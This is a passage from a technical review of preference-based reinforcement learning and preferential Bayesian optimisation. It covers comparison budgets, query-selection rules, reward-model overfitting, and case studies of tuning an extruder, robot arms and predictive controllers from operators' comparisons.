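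Most real tasks lie between these extremes. A reward model helps by linking the policies, so that one answer changes the predicted reward of every policy that passes through similar states. But the program also has to learn those links. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used small neural networks as reward models, and even these have 4,096 connections between their two inner layers. Their limit of 60 answers gives at most 60 bits, so much depends on how the network happens to generalise.

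The learner also starts without good policies and has to find them, so many early comparisons concern behaviour it will soon abandon. The credit assignment problem further increases the number of comparisons needed, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) treats it as the main difficulty for theory.

### Reported budgets

By 2017, researchers had reported using 5 to 40 comparisons for toy tasks, several hundred for deep neural networks, and 2.12 million for learning from chess annotations. Recent studies of deep networks mostly use 50 to 10,000.

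Many of these experiments use Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, or the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to walk and run. The table draws on *SENIOR*, *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) and *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In every row, the answers came from a scripted judge, a program that answers from the task's known reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Source |
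|---|---|---|
| Running, pressing a button, opening a window | 100 | Bai and colleagues |
| Locking a door, pressing a handle, opening or closing a window | 250 | *SENIOR* |
| Closing a door or a window | 500 | Nabail and colleagues |
| Opening or unlocking a door | 1,000 | *SENIOR* |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | Nabail and colleagues |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 4,000 | Bai and colleagues |
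| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | Nabail and colleagues |
| Hammering a nail | 10,000 | Nabail and colleagues |

Researchers set these budgets in advance, so the budgets are neither the minimum needed nor a guarantee of success. The hammering robot received 10,000 answers, but its success rate averaged only 29.9% over training.

The counts also leave out how long each answer takes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports results by minutes of judging time, because its comparisons took longer than the simpler labels it also tested. After 20 minutes of judging, the comparisons still gave considerably better performance.

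### Choosing the pair

Choosing pairs at random wastes many of the operator's answers. If the reward model already predicts with 90% confidence that the operator will prefer the first run, and that confidence is justified, the answer provides only 0.47 bits of information on average.

The most common way to reduce the number of comparisons is ensemble disagreement, which selects the pair on which several reward models' predictions differ most. A simpler rule, entropy, selects the pair for which the average prediction is closest to 50%. But the average can be 50% either because the models' predictions differ or because they all give the judge an equal chance of choosing either option. In the second case, the judge's answer provides no useful training information.

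Information gain separates the two cases. It takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the program knew the true reward:

$$I=H(y)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta)\big]$$

*y* is the answer, θ is one possible reward model, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally plausible reward models, the formula gives the following values.

| Predicted chance that the judge prefers the first run | Information gain |
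|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 100% and 60% | 0.24 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits |

Disagreement gives the second and third rows the same score because the predictions are 40 points apart in both. Information gain scores the third row twice as high as the second because the first model there predicts one answer with certainty, so a single contrary answer would rule that model out.

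Zhou and Biyik tested three rules for selecting questions, each with five ways of representing uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks. Information gain was the only rule with which all five representations did at least as well as with random questions.

The usual obstacle to using information gain is computing time, because the program needs many plausible reward models and, with an ensemble, has to retrain each one after every answer. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, avoids this retraining. It describes the reward network with only 200 adjustable numbers and keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over them. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The program can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution without training any of them.

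With 60 synthetic answers per task, the method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out answers as well or better. The trained policies performed about equally well whichever method had learned the reward. The method's clearest benefit is therefore speed, which matters if an operator is waiting for the next question.

### Finding the best policy without learning the whole reward

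Disagreement and information gain, as described so far, both aim to improve the reward model everywhere, but the plant only needs to find the best policy. That can take as few as ten error-free answers, while ranking all 1,000 policies takes at least 8,530, because there are about 2⁸⁵³⁰ possible orders.

The reward models for the press may disagree most about extreme temperatures, where the program has little data. But if every policy that reaches those temperatures is clearly bad, learning which is worst doesn't help find the best policy. *OPRIDE* (2026), which works with recorded data, makes the same criticism of choosing comparisons by disagreement.

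A better approach is to compare only policies that could still be the best. One version of the algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues does this by random sampling:

1. The program fits a reward to the answers so far and works out which other rewards would also be consistent with them.
2. It draws one of these plausible rewards at random.
3. It computes the best policy for that reward.
4. It runs the policy, obtains a new comparison and updates the fit.

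The method only runs policies that are best under some plausible reward. As answers accumulate, the plausible rewards become more alike, and so do these policies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove limits on the total loss during learning and on how far the final policy falls short of the best.

Earlier algorithms with similar guarantees searched for the most favourable plausible reward at each step, which can take an impractical amount of computing. Random sampling avoids that search, but step 3 still requires a routine that can find the best policy for any reward. A simulator can provide this routine, but a plant without a simulator would have to run the press many times.

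In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues also aim directly to find the best policy, starting from an existing set of comparisons that may be biased. Their method would suit a plant where staff have old judgements they do not fully trust.

Nabail and colleagues use a simpler rule, which scores each pair of segments by adding the average predicted chance that the first wins to the spread of the predictions. On the harder tasks they tested, this rule beat both disagreement and entropy, even though it favours pairs whose answer the models can largely predict, which yield little information by the information-gain formula. This is probably because it concentrates the questions on segments with high predicted reward, which are the ones a good policy will produce.

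### Pairs that are hard to judge

The formulas above assume that the judge's error rate is known, but a pair that is very informative in theory may show the judge almost nothing. *SENIOR* gives the example of a segment in which the robot barely moves. The reward models' predictions for it may be very uncertain, but a person has nothing to compare and may well answer wrongly.

To select pairs of segments for comparison, *SENIOR* first keeps those in which the robot's hand moves most, then picks those in which the direction of movement differs most between the two segments. It also gives the robot a temporary bonus for visiting states that are common in the judged segments but rare in its own experience.

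On six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 answers each, the method's final success rate averaged 97%, compared with 70% for the best competing method. On the door-locking task, it reached nearly 100% success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

These results don't show that the pairs were easier for people, because the scripted judge simply computes the reward of both segments. The gain must come from something other than easier comparisons, probably from segments that contain more of the task and from the exploration bonus, which also helped when used alone.

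*DAPPER* (2025) addresses the same problem by training a new policy in each round and comparing it with an earlier one. A separate model predicts which pairs of policies the judge can tell apart, and the program favours those. Training a new policy every round is easy in a simulator but would take a lot of resources on a press.

Helping the judge may also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) identify which features of a task a person's earlier teaching left unclear. They then ask for comparisons that target those features, and explain what to look for in each one. A clinician might be told, for example, that two insulin records differ mainly in how insulin was managed in the early morning. In simulation, targeting the questions improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method when there were few questions. That figure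 does not include any effect of the explanations.

### Outdated questions

A program that draws pairs from all its past experience will often ask about behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so the operator may spend an hour comparing obsolete start-ups. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identified this problem and proposed drawing the pairs from recent runs.

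Asking only about recent behaviour does not reliably help on its own. In the *SENIOR* experiments, a method that did this averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE, an older method without this restriction.

The questions can become too narrow. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a reward model's reliability depends on how much behaviour the judged segments cover. If the operator sees only the current way of running the press, the reward model can't predict much about a better way.

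*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called PoLiCER. It selects segments that the current policy would be likely to produce, regardless of their date, so an old run can still be useful if the learner would behave the same way today.

Because these questions are narrow, the reward model can overfit to the earliest answers. PoLiCER monitors the learner's value estimates (its predictions of total future reward) to decide whether to reset them and the reward model, so that both can be relearned without the early bias. Heo and colleagues report that the method consistently beat existing ones on walking and robot-arm tasks.

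### Getting more from each answer

Most of the methods in this section start from PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which made two changes to the approach of Christiano and colleagues.

The first is unsupervised pre-training. Before people compare any of its behaviour, the robot spends time (9,000 steps in later experiments) trying to reach many different states. The first comparisons then show varied behaviour, whereas an untrained robot mostly twitches in place. A plant could do the same only by deliberately varying its runs, many of which would produce scrap.

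The second is relabelling. The learner stores its past runs with the reward that the reward model gave each step. When new answers change the reward model, those stored rewards are out of date, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them. Early runs can then still be used to train the policy much later. This mainly reduces the number of runs needed, while the pre-training makes the early answers more useful.

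SURF, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets more training data from the same human answers. If the reward model is very confident about a pair that nobody has judged, SURF uses the model's prediction, called a pseudo-label, as the answer. SURF also cuts shorter pieces out of the segments in a judged pair and keeps the same answer for the shorter pair.

Both techniques can produce wrong labels. When a confident prediction is mistaken, using it as a label trains the model to repeat the mistake. And if a clinician rejected a fortnight of insulin doses because of one episode of dangerously low blood sugar, a shorter excerpt without that episode should not keep the "rejected" label.

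The evidence on SURF is mixed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), SURF had an average score of 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.46, where 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. Bai and colleagues tested a different set of tasks, on which SURF scored 0.43 and PEBBLE 0.53.

Ranking runs can give more information per run than comparing them in separate pairs. Ten runs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a complete ranking can carry up to 21.8 bits, while dividing the same runs into five pairs gives at most 5 bits. Ranking also takes more work from the judge, since sorting ten items requires at least 22 pairwise judgements in the worst case.

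Judgements from related tasks can also reduce the number of new comparisons needed. Hejna and Sadigh, as summarised by Nabail and colleagues, first train a reward model on similar tasks and then adapt it to the new one. A plant that changes to a new mould might start from judgements about last year's housing, provided that operators object to the same defects in both.

### Rewards that encode the dynamics

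An ordinary reward model learns only from judged segments, although the learner has recorded far more data. Metcalf and colleagues use the unjudged steps to train part of the network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then build the reward model on that part.

For the insulin patient, this would mean first learning how each dose affects glucose. The reward model would then treat two different doses as similar if they led to the same reading, perhaps because of different meals, so an answer about one would also inform the prediction for the other. The clinician does no extra work, because the glucose record supplies the next state.

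Metcalf and colleagues report that their method needed only 50 answers to match the performance earlier methods reached with 500. The table gives their scores for three simulated bodies, and the last column shows the better of their two versions.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 answers | PEBBLE, 50 answers | With dynamics, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
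| Running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The tenfold saving holds for four-legged walking and nearly holds for the other two tasks. With the same 50 answers, the gain over PEBBLE is large in all three tasks. The gain did not fully extend to robot arms. One version failed completely on both arm tasks in the main comparison, and the other raised the button-pressing score only from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 answers.

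### Overfitting and overestimation

A reward model trained on few comparisons can easily fit all of them and still be wrong elsewhere. The usual loss makes this worse because, when a clinician prefers one course of treatment to another, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between them grows, so training keeps widening it.

Bai and colleagues put a limit on the gap. Their method, STAR, treats every answer as slightly uncertain, replacing the target of 1 with 1 − ε. The loss is then smallest when the gap between the two total rewards is

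$$R_1-R_2=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Tasks with fewer answers worked better with a larger ε, as one would expect if the danger of overfitting is greater there.

The policy adds a second error because it chooses the actions with the highest estimated value, which tend to be the ones whose value is overestimated. STAR therefore trains another, more conservative value estimate, using only actions that the learner has tried, and keeps the policy close to the actions with the highest value under that estimate. On a running task, the learner overestimated its future reward by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

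Across six tasks with 100 to 4,000 answers, STAR averaged 0.94 of the score of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 0.70 for Meta-Reward-Net, the best earlier method. Most of this 34.8% improvement came from the robot-arm tasks. The gain on the walking and running tasks was about 13%.

The two corrections worked better together than alone on the window-opening task. The success rate was 65% with both, 50% with only the cautious estimate, 41% with only the limit on the gap, and 10% with neither.

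Bai and colleagues also asked people for answers. With 50 questions per skill, simulated bodies learned to march, prowl, jump high and do a backflip. The results were demonstrated but not measured against other methods. Still, they show that a person's answers to 50 questions can be enough to teach a recognisable skill.

### Planning with a learned model

In most of these methods, the learner tries actions first, and the program then searches those runs for useful comparisons. If the runs contain nothing informative, careful selection can't help. UBP2, the method of Nabail and colleagues, instead uses the uncertainty to decide what the robot does next.

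The program learns both a reward model and a model of how the system responds to actions. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible action sequences, looking 7 or 11 steps ahead, and improves the best candidates over several rounds. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the system's response and the long-term value. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the program plans again. Once the budget of answers runs out, the program stops planning and the learned policy chooses the actions.

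Nabail and colleagues tested a planner with uncertainty bonuses and special query selection on ten Meta-World tasks, using 500 to 10,000 answers per task. Its success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two methods without a learned model of the system. Without the bonuses and query selection, the planner reached 62.6%, so planning alone contributed almost nothing. Removing only the query selection lowered success to 69.3%, which eliminated about half of the gain over the planner alone.

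A bonus for uncertainty rewards the robot for going where nobody knows what will happen. This is harmless in a simulator, but it could damage the moulds in a press, and it would be hard to defend when treating a patient.

Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonus after training so that the planner would avoid uncertainty. Success fell from 86.2% to 51.0% on one task and from 36.4% to 6.4% on another. They suspect that their measure of uncertainty is useful for exploring but is not a reliable sign of risk. A plant therefore could not expect to make this system safe just by reversing the bonus.

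### Dropping the reward model

Reward models can overfit, and learners can exploit their mistakes. One way to avoid this is to learn a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does this with comparisons of segments that need not start in the same state.

The algorithm needs a measure of how much better one segment is than the other, which a single answer doesn't give. It therefore collects many answers about the same pair and converts the proportion favouring one segment into a difference in reward. If 37 of 50 answers favour the first segment, the proportion is 0.74, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to that difference.

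In three simulated walking and swimming tasks, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat the other methods without reward models when runs were long, but it needed a very large number of answers. Training took 100 rounds. In each round, the simulated judge compared segments equal in total length to 45 pairs of whole runs and gave 50 answers per pair of segments. For runs of 1,000 steps cut into segments of 50 steps, that adds up to 90,000 pairs and 4.5 million answers over the whole training.

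Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where answers are easy to obtain. For other settings, they suggest automated judges or a learned preference model, although the learned model would bring back many of the problems they wanted to avoid.

Their analysis of segment length is useful beyond their own method. If a judge can view *N* steps in total and each segment has *L* steps, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

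$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}+\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\log(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and ν is the judge's largest possible error in guessing what happens after the segment ends. Shorter segments increase the first term because the judge has to guess more. Longer segments increase the second because the judge sees fewer of them. In simulation, the best length rose with the amount of material the judge could view. A clinician with little time might therefore do better to compare single days than whole fortnights, if a day shows enough of what a dose will lead to.

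### Scripted judges and simulated robots

All the success rates and scores above for SENIOR, STAR, UBP2, PreferenceEKF, SP3O and the dynamics-aware rewards come from training with scripted or synthetic judges, in simulation or on recorded simulator data. *SENIOR* also tested finished policies on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. The arm opened a door in 85% of attempts and closed a box in 60%, compared with 55% and 35% for the best competing methods. Nobody compared runs of the real arm to train these policies, so the trials tested only whether they worked outside the simulator.

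A scripted judge typically adds up a reward over the steps of a segment, which is what most reward models assume judges do. Experiments with scripted judges can show that the program recovers such a reward from few answers, but not whether operators or clinicians judge this way. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many human annotators, none of the methods they tested predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences.

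In the *SENIOR* experiments, performance on the door-locking task fell sharply when 10% of the answers were wrong. The information bound suggests that this error rate should roughly double the number of answers needed, but it assumes an ideal method that knows the error rate.

A method that needs few comparisons can still need many runs. *SENIOR* used a million simulator steps along with its 250 answers. A press that changed its settings once a minute would have to run continuously for almost two years to complete that many steps.

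The budgets also leave out tuning. Nabail and colleagues chose the planning distance separately for each task. *SENIOR* reports the best of several settings for its exploration bonus and, for the real arm, uses the best policy from several training runs. In a simulator, the known reward shows at once which setting or policy is best. A plant or clinic has no such reward, so its judges would have to make more comparisons than the budget includes.

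## How can an operator tune a machine by comparing its products?

Deep reinforcement learning needs many runs partly because its policies are large. A neural network that picks an action in every state contains thousands of adjustable numbers. An operator who sets up a moulding press chooses four: the melt temperature, mould temperature, injection pressure and cooling time. The operator then starts the press, looks at the housings and adjusts the settings. If the settings stay fixed during a run, the policy consists of only those four numbers.

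Many industrial tasks have this form. Even when a machine has to react from second to second, engineers have usually fixed the structure of its controller, leaving only the parameters to choose. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports that many such controllers have a few to several tens of parameters, and that specialised search methods for such small problems often need much less data than deep reinforcement learning.

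Preferential Bayesian optimisation is a search of this kind that learns only from comparisons. It estimates how quality depends on the settings and chooses each trial for its expected value or the information it is likely to provide. It avoids the credit assignment problem within a run because the settings stay fixed throughout.

A fixed list of settings cannot respond to a changing state. Suppose the best melt temperature is 230 °C for dry pellets and 240 °C for damp ones. A search for one fixed temperature may end at 235 °C, which is wrong for both, or at whatever suited the weather during the trials. The engineers could also tune a second number, the degrees to add for each point of moisture, but someone would have to know that moisture matters, and the trials would have to include damp days. For the insulin patient, a fixed dose would be dangerous because it would not change with the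 glucose reading.

The best settings also change over time, so a plant may need to repeat the search. *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets et al., 2025) lists changes in raw materials, the weather, the task and wear as reasons why operators have to retune machines.

### Estimating quality from comparisons

Settings *x* produce a product of quality *f*(*x*). Nobody can measure *f* directly. The judge, who may be an operator or a patient adjusting a device by feel, can only compare products.

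The program describes what it knows about *f* with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. For every choice of settings it gives an expected quality and an uncertainty, and for every two choices it gives a covariance, which measures how closely their qualities go together. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use a common formula for the covariance:

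$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d}\frac{(x_d-x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\right)$$

σ_f sets how much quality varies overall, and ℓ_d is the length scale of setting *d*, roughly the distance over which quality changes noticeably. If the melt temperature has a length scale of 10 °C, the qualities at two temperatures 5 °C apart have a correlation of 0.88. At 20 °C apart the correlation is 0.14, and at 30 °C it is 0.01. An answer about 230 °C is therefore useful for predicting quality at 235 °C and almost useless at 260 °C. Each setting has its own length scale, which the program can fit to the answers. A setting that hardly matters gets a long one.

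The program also needs a rule that connects quality to answers. The usual rule assumes that the judge perceives each product's quality with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and chooses the product that seems better. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, write the resulting probability as

$$P(x\succ x')=\Phi\left(\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

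where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. In practice this differs little from the Bradley–Terry model. With σ = 1 and a quality difference of 1 it gives 0.76, where Bradley–Terry gives 0.73.

Before the operator's first answer, the expected quality is the same at every setting. If the operator prefers the housing made at 235 °C to the one made at 220 °C, the expected quality rises around 235 °C, falls around 220 °C and hardly changes at 270 °C. The exact updated model is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program replaces it with an approximation. De Witte and colleagues cite work showing that the most common approximation, Laplace's method, can be poor because the true distribution is lopsided.

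### Choosing the next trial

An acquisition function gives every possible next trial a score, and the program runs the trial with the highest score. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) names one widely used choice, the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

$$\text{EUBO}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(x),f(x')\}\big]$$

Suppose the best housing so far has an estimated quality of 1.0, with almost no uncertainty. A nearby setting has an expected quality of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a distant one has an expected quality of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 1. A comparison with the current best scores 1.01 for the nearby setting and 1.27 for the distant one, so the program tries the distant one. The operator can keep the new setting if the result is good, and otherwise can go back to the old one, having lost one trial.

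This works less well as the number of settings grows, because there is more unexplored space to search. Menn and colleagues therefore search near a good starting point. One of their methods stays within a small region and adjusts its size, and two others use the comparisons to estimate which direction improves quality. In simulation, local search helped most when there were many settings and the optima were sharply peaked. Searching the whole space remained competitive for smooth problems with few settings. Local search also tends to produce fewer bad trials, which matters if each bad trial produces a batch of scrap.

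### When two products look the same

An operator comparing two similar housings will often see no difference. Instead of counting such a tie as half a vote for each product, Erarslan and colleagues give the answer "the same" its own probability. It depends on an indifference threshold γ, the smallest difference in quality that the judge can notice. If Δ is the quality of the new product minus that of the old one, then

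$$P(\text{new better})=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad P(\text{old better})=\Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta-\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

and "the same" has the remaining probability. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to the two-answer rule. When the threshold is as large as the perception error σ, the probabilities are as follows.

| True difference | New better | The same | Old better |
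|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| One threshold | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Three thresholds | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

The program fits γ to the answers along with the length scales, so a judge who often answers "the same" gets a larger threshold.

Erarslan and colleagues also use the threshold to choose the next product. Their acquisition function is

$$\alpha(x)=H(R)-\mathbb{E}_{f^*}\big[H(R\mid f^*)\big]$$

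where *R* is the judge's next answer, *H* measures uncertainty and *f\** is the highest quality that any settings can reach. It has the same form as the information gain for reward models, but only information about the best achievable quality counts. If the new product is likely to look the same as the last one, or to be obviously better or worse, the program can already guess the answer. It therefore favours products about one threshold apart.

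They tested the method on seven standard mathematical functions with a simulated judge, which counted two results as the same if they differed by less than a threshold of 4% of the range from worst to best. Roughly 10% to 35% of random pairs fell within that threshold. After 30 iterations, the method had the smallest average shortfall from the optimum on all seven. On one function, the shortfall was 2.0% of the range, compared with 3.1% for the same method without a threshold and 3.4% for EUBO. EUBO did better when the simulated judge always had a definite preference. The threshold began to matter once about a tenth of random pairs looked the same.

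### Production and evaluation costs

Most papers on preferential Bayesian optimisation measure progress by the number of comparisons, but De Witte and colleagues argue that the number of experiments is more meaningful. Erarslan and colleagues count both the production cost, *c*ₚ, and the evaluation cost, *c*ₑ. There are three basic ways to use a budget.

| What the judge compares | Cost per round | Best when |
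|---|---|---|
| Two new products | 2*c*ₚ + *c*ₑ | Production is almost free |
| One new product with the previous one | *c*ₚ + *c*ₑ | The two costs are similar |
| One new product with *L* old ones | *c*ₚ + *Lc*ₑ | Production is much more expensive |

The last column comes from simulations in which Erarslan and colleagues ran EUBO in all three ways, with *L* = 5. Reusing the previous product has little disadvantage even when production is free, so it is a reasonable default for a plant that doesn't know its costs well.

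The moulding press needs two hours for a run, and comparing two housings might take five minutes. An extruder that needs seven and a half minutes for each step is a very different case. Leaving aside the first few products, which have nothing or too little to be compared with, the budgets work out like this:

| Method | Press, 40 hours | Extruder, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two new products | 18 products, 9 comparisons | 42 products, 21 comparisons |
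| One new, one old | 19 products, 19 comparisons | 32 products, 32 comparisons |
| One new, five old | 16 products, 80 comparisons | 10 products, 50 comparisons |

At the press, comparing each new housing with five old ones quadruples the number of answers and reduces the number of runs by only three. At the extruder, the same approach leaves just ten products, which is very few for exploring several settings.

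Unlike old housings, food doesn't keep on a shelf. If a judge needs a fresh sample, comparing a new product with older ones means storing and reheating the older ones. Erarslan and colleagues treat this as a third cost, for retrieval.

### Tuning a food extruder

Erarslan and colleagues tried the method on a twin-screw extruder, a machine that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute. The extruder heats and mixes a powder, here half pea and half hemp protein, and pushes it through a cooling die. Whenever researchers change the ingredients, they have to find new settings, and doing this by hand may take a full working day.

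The study varied three settings: the barrel temperature from 110 to 160 °C, the water feed from 250 to 450 millilitres an hour, and the screw speed from 200 to 900 revolutions a minute. In the steps the operators used, these ranges give 16,065 combinations. After a change of settings, the new material took 5 to 10 minutes to come through. Judging it took about as long, because the operator had to consider several properties at once, such as fibre length and toughness.

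Three operators took part, with experience ranging from novice or intermediate to expert. Each went through 30 iterations:

1. A fourth operator made 15 samples with settings spread evenly over the permitted ranges, and froze them.
2. Each of the three operators received reheated pieces of these samples and compared each sample with the one before it.
3. The program fitted its model to the answers and proposed new settings.
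4. The operator made a sample with those settings and compared it, still warm, with the previous one. If the settings seemed likely to block the machine or give clearly flawed material, the operator stopped the run and marked the sample as worse.
5. Steps 3 and 4 continued until there were 15 new samples. For the 25th and 30th samples overall, the program proposed the settings it rated best, instead of the most informative ones.

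Each operator answered "the same" two to four times. All three judged their final product good enough for the next stage of research. Each then tried one to four times to find better settings by hand, but none preferred the results to the program's recommendation.

Their final settings differed, however. One operator preferred a balance of temperature and water, another found two distinct regions acceptable, and the third strongly favoured a high water content. The method finds the settings that one judge prefers, so a plant might end up with different settings on each shift.

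From these figures, each operator would need 3.7 to 7.3 hours. Making and judging 15 new samples takes 2.5 to 5 hours, at 10 to 20 minutes each, and the 14 comparisons among the frozen samples take another 1.2 to 2.3 hours. An operator who also had to make the first 15 samples would need about 5 to 10 hours. Waiting may add another hour, because the program took about five minutes per iteration and cannot choose new settings until it has the latest answer.

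That is close to the working day that manual tuning may take, so the study gives no evidence that the method saves time. A more plausible benefit is that a less experienced operator could make an acceptable product by following the program.

Even that is uncertain, because the study had no control group that tuned the same mixture by hand from the start, or with random settings, for the same number of hours. There was also no objective optimum, because the target was each operator's own opinion. One to four further attempts at the end of a long session are a weak test of whether better settings exist. Erarslan and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of feasibility, not a controlled comparison. An easy improvement would be to have the operators compare the recommended product with the best of the first 15 samples without knowing which was which.

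### An expert's choices against the expert's formula

De Witte and colleagues tuned the controller of a robot arm that pushes a block to a target. The controller has four parameters, which set how quickly it corrects different errors. In each tuning run, an expert compared 15 pairs of pushes, which required 30 experiments. They would expect an expert tuning by hand to need roughly the same number of steps. A push took about 20 seconds with one poor setting and about 6 with the best.

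The expert also wrote a cost function with three terms, for the duration of the push, the distance from the target and jerky sideways movement. At first the weights for distance and jerkiness were each 10 times the weight for duration. After seeing which pushes they had preferred, the expert raised these to about 214 and 314 times. The expert's preferences still differed from the revised cost function's rankings in several comparisons, mostly among the poorer pushes.

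De Witte and colleagues then fitted one Gaussian process to all the expert's answers and used it as a cost function for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which needs no judge. The settings it found worked well on the real robot and satisfied the expert. The researchers also report that this learned function matched the expert's decisions better than the written one, but the comparison is partly circular because the learned function had been fitted to those decisions. It takes the four settings as its input, so it applies only to this robot and task, whereas a written formula for time, distance and smoothness could score any push.

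In some runs, the search got stuck proposing values at the edge of the permitted range for one setting. An operator would notice this quickly. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a variant called coactive feedback, in which the user can replace the program's proposed trial with another.

### Tuning a controller that plans ahead

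Refineries, chemical plants and vehicles often use model predictive control. Like the planner in UBP2, the controller repeatedly uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, then carries out only the first action. Its behaviour depends on the current state and on settings such as how far ahead it looks and how heavily it penalises abrupt changes.

Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, tuned such settings with GLISp, an algorithm by Bemporad and Piga that does not use a Gaussian process. It estimates the cost of each choice of settings θ as a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each trial, and selects weights that give the preferred trial in each comparison a lower cost, allowing some violations in case the judge is inconsistent. The next trial is the one that minimises

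$$a(\theta)=\frac{\hat J(\theta)}{\Delta\hat J}-\delta\,z(\theta)$$

where Ĵ is the estimated cost, ΔĴ is its range over the trials so far, and *z* is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them. The constant δ therefore controls how much the program explores. The judge compares each new trial with the best so far, so *N* trials need only *N* − 1 comparisons.

They ran two simulated cases, each with 50 experiments and 49 comparisons judged by the first author. The first case was a chemical reactor with three settings. The result was about as good as that of an automatic search with a written score, which also used 50 experiments, plus an unrecorded number of trials to get the score right. The second case was a car with five settings that had to overtake safely. They could not find a suitable written score for it.

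Each reactor experiment lasted up to 48 simulated hours, so all 50 could take up to 100 days on a real reactor. *C-GLISp* (2021) extends the algorithm by having the operator also judge whether each trial was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The operator can then report an unacceptable trial directly, without having to express this through a comparison.

*Pairwise Preferences-Based Optimization of a Path-Based Velocity Planner in Robotic Sealing Tasks* (Roveda, Maggioni et al., 2021) applied GLISp to a real robot arm that lays a bead of sealant along a curved path. If the arm moves too slowly, material piles up, and if it moves too fast, the bead becomes thin. Eight settings determined the arm's speed on straight lines and curves and its maximum acceleration. The operator compared five random trials with one another, then compared each of 15 further trials with the best so far, making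 25 comparisons from 20 trials. Besides making these comparisons, the operator judged every trial acceptable or not on six criteria, such as vibration and evenness in tight curves.

Unlike the extrusion study, this one measured the product. Roveda and colleagues used a 5 mm wide nozzle and measured the bead's thickness at 60 points.

| Method | Trials | Mean thickness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
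| Copying an operator's demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 3.3 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Tuning by hand | 30 | 3.5 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Tuning by comparisons | 20 | 4.7 mm | 0.3 mm |

Tuning by comparisons produced a much more even bead than tuning by hand, in fewer trials. This is the best evidence here that the method can improve a physical product, though it comes from one tuning run per method. The manual tuning stopped once the quality was acceptable, so more trials might have narrowed the gap. The manual tuning also came first, and anyone who watched those 30 trials would have been a more experienced judge afterwards.

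### Learning the controller's objective

All these studies search for good settings directly. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, instead fit a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of trajectories to learn the objective function that the controller minimises. The controller then calculates the best action for the current state. Unlike a fixed list of settings, it can respond as the state changes, provided that the engineers have a good model of the system.

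In the simulation, a controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. The program recorded 50 trajectories under randomly chosen controllers, and a scripted judge made between 20 and 1,000 comparisons of them. Fifty trajectories form 1,225 pairs, so even 1,000 comparisons needed no further runs. This suits a plant where making products costs much more than judging them.

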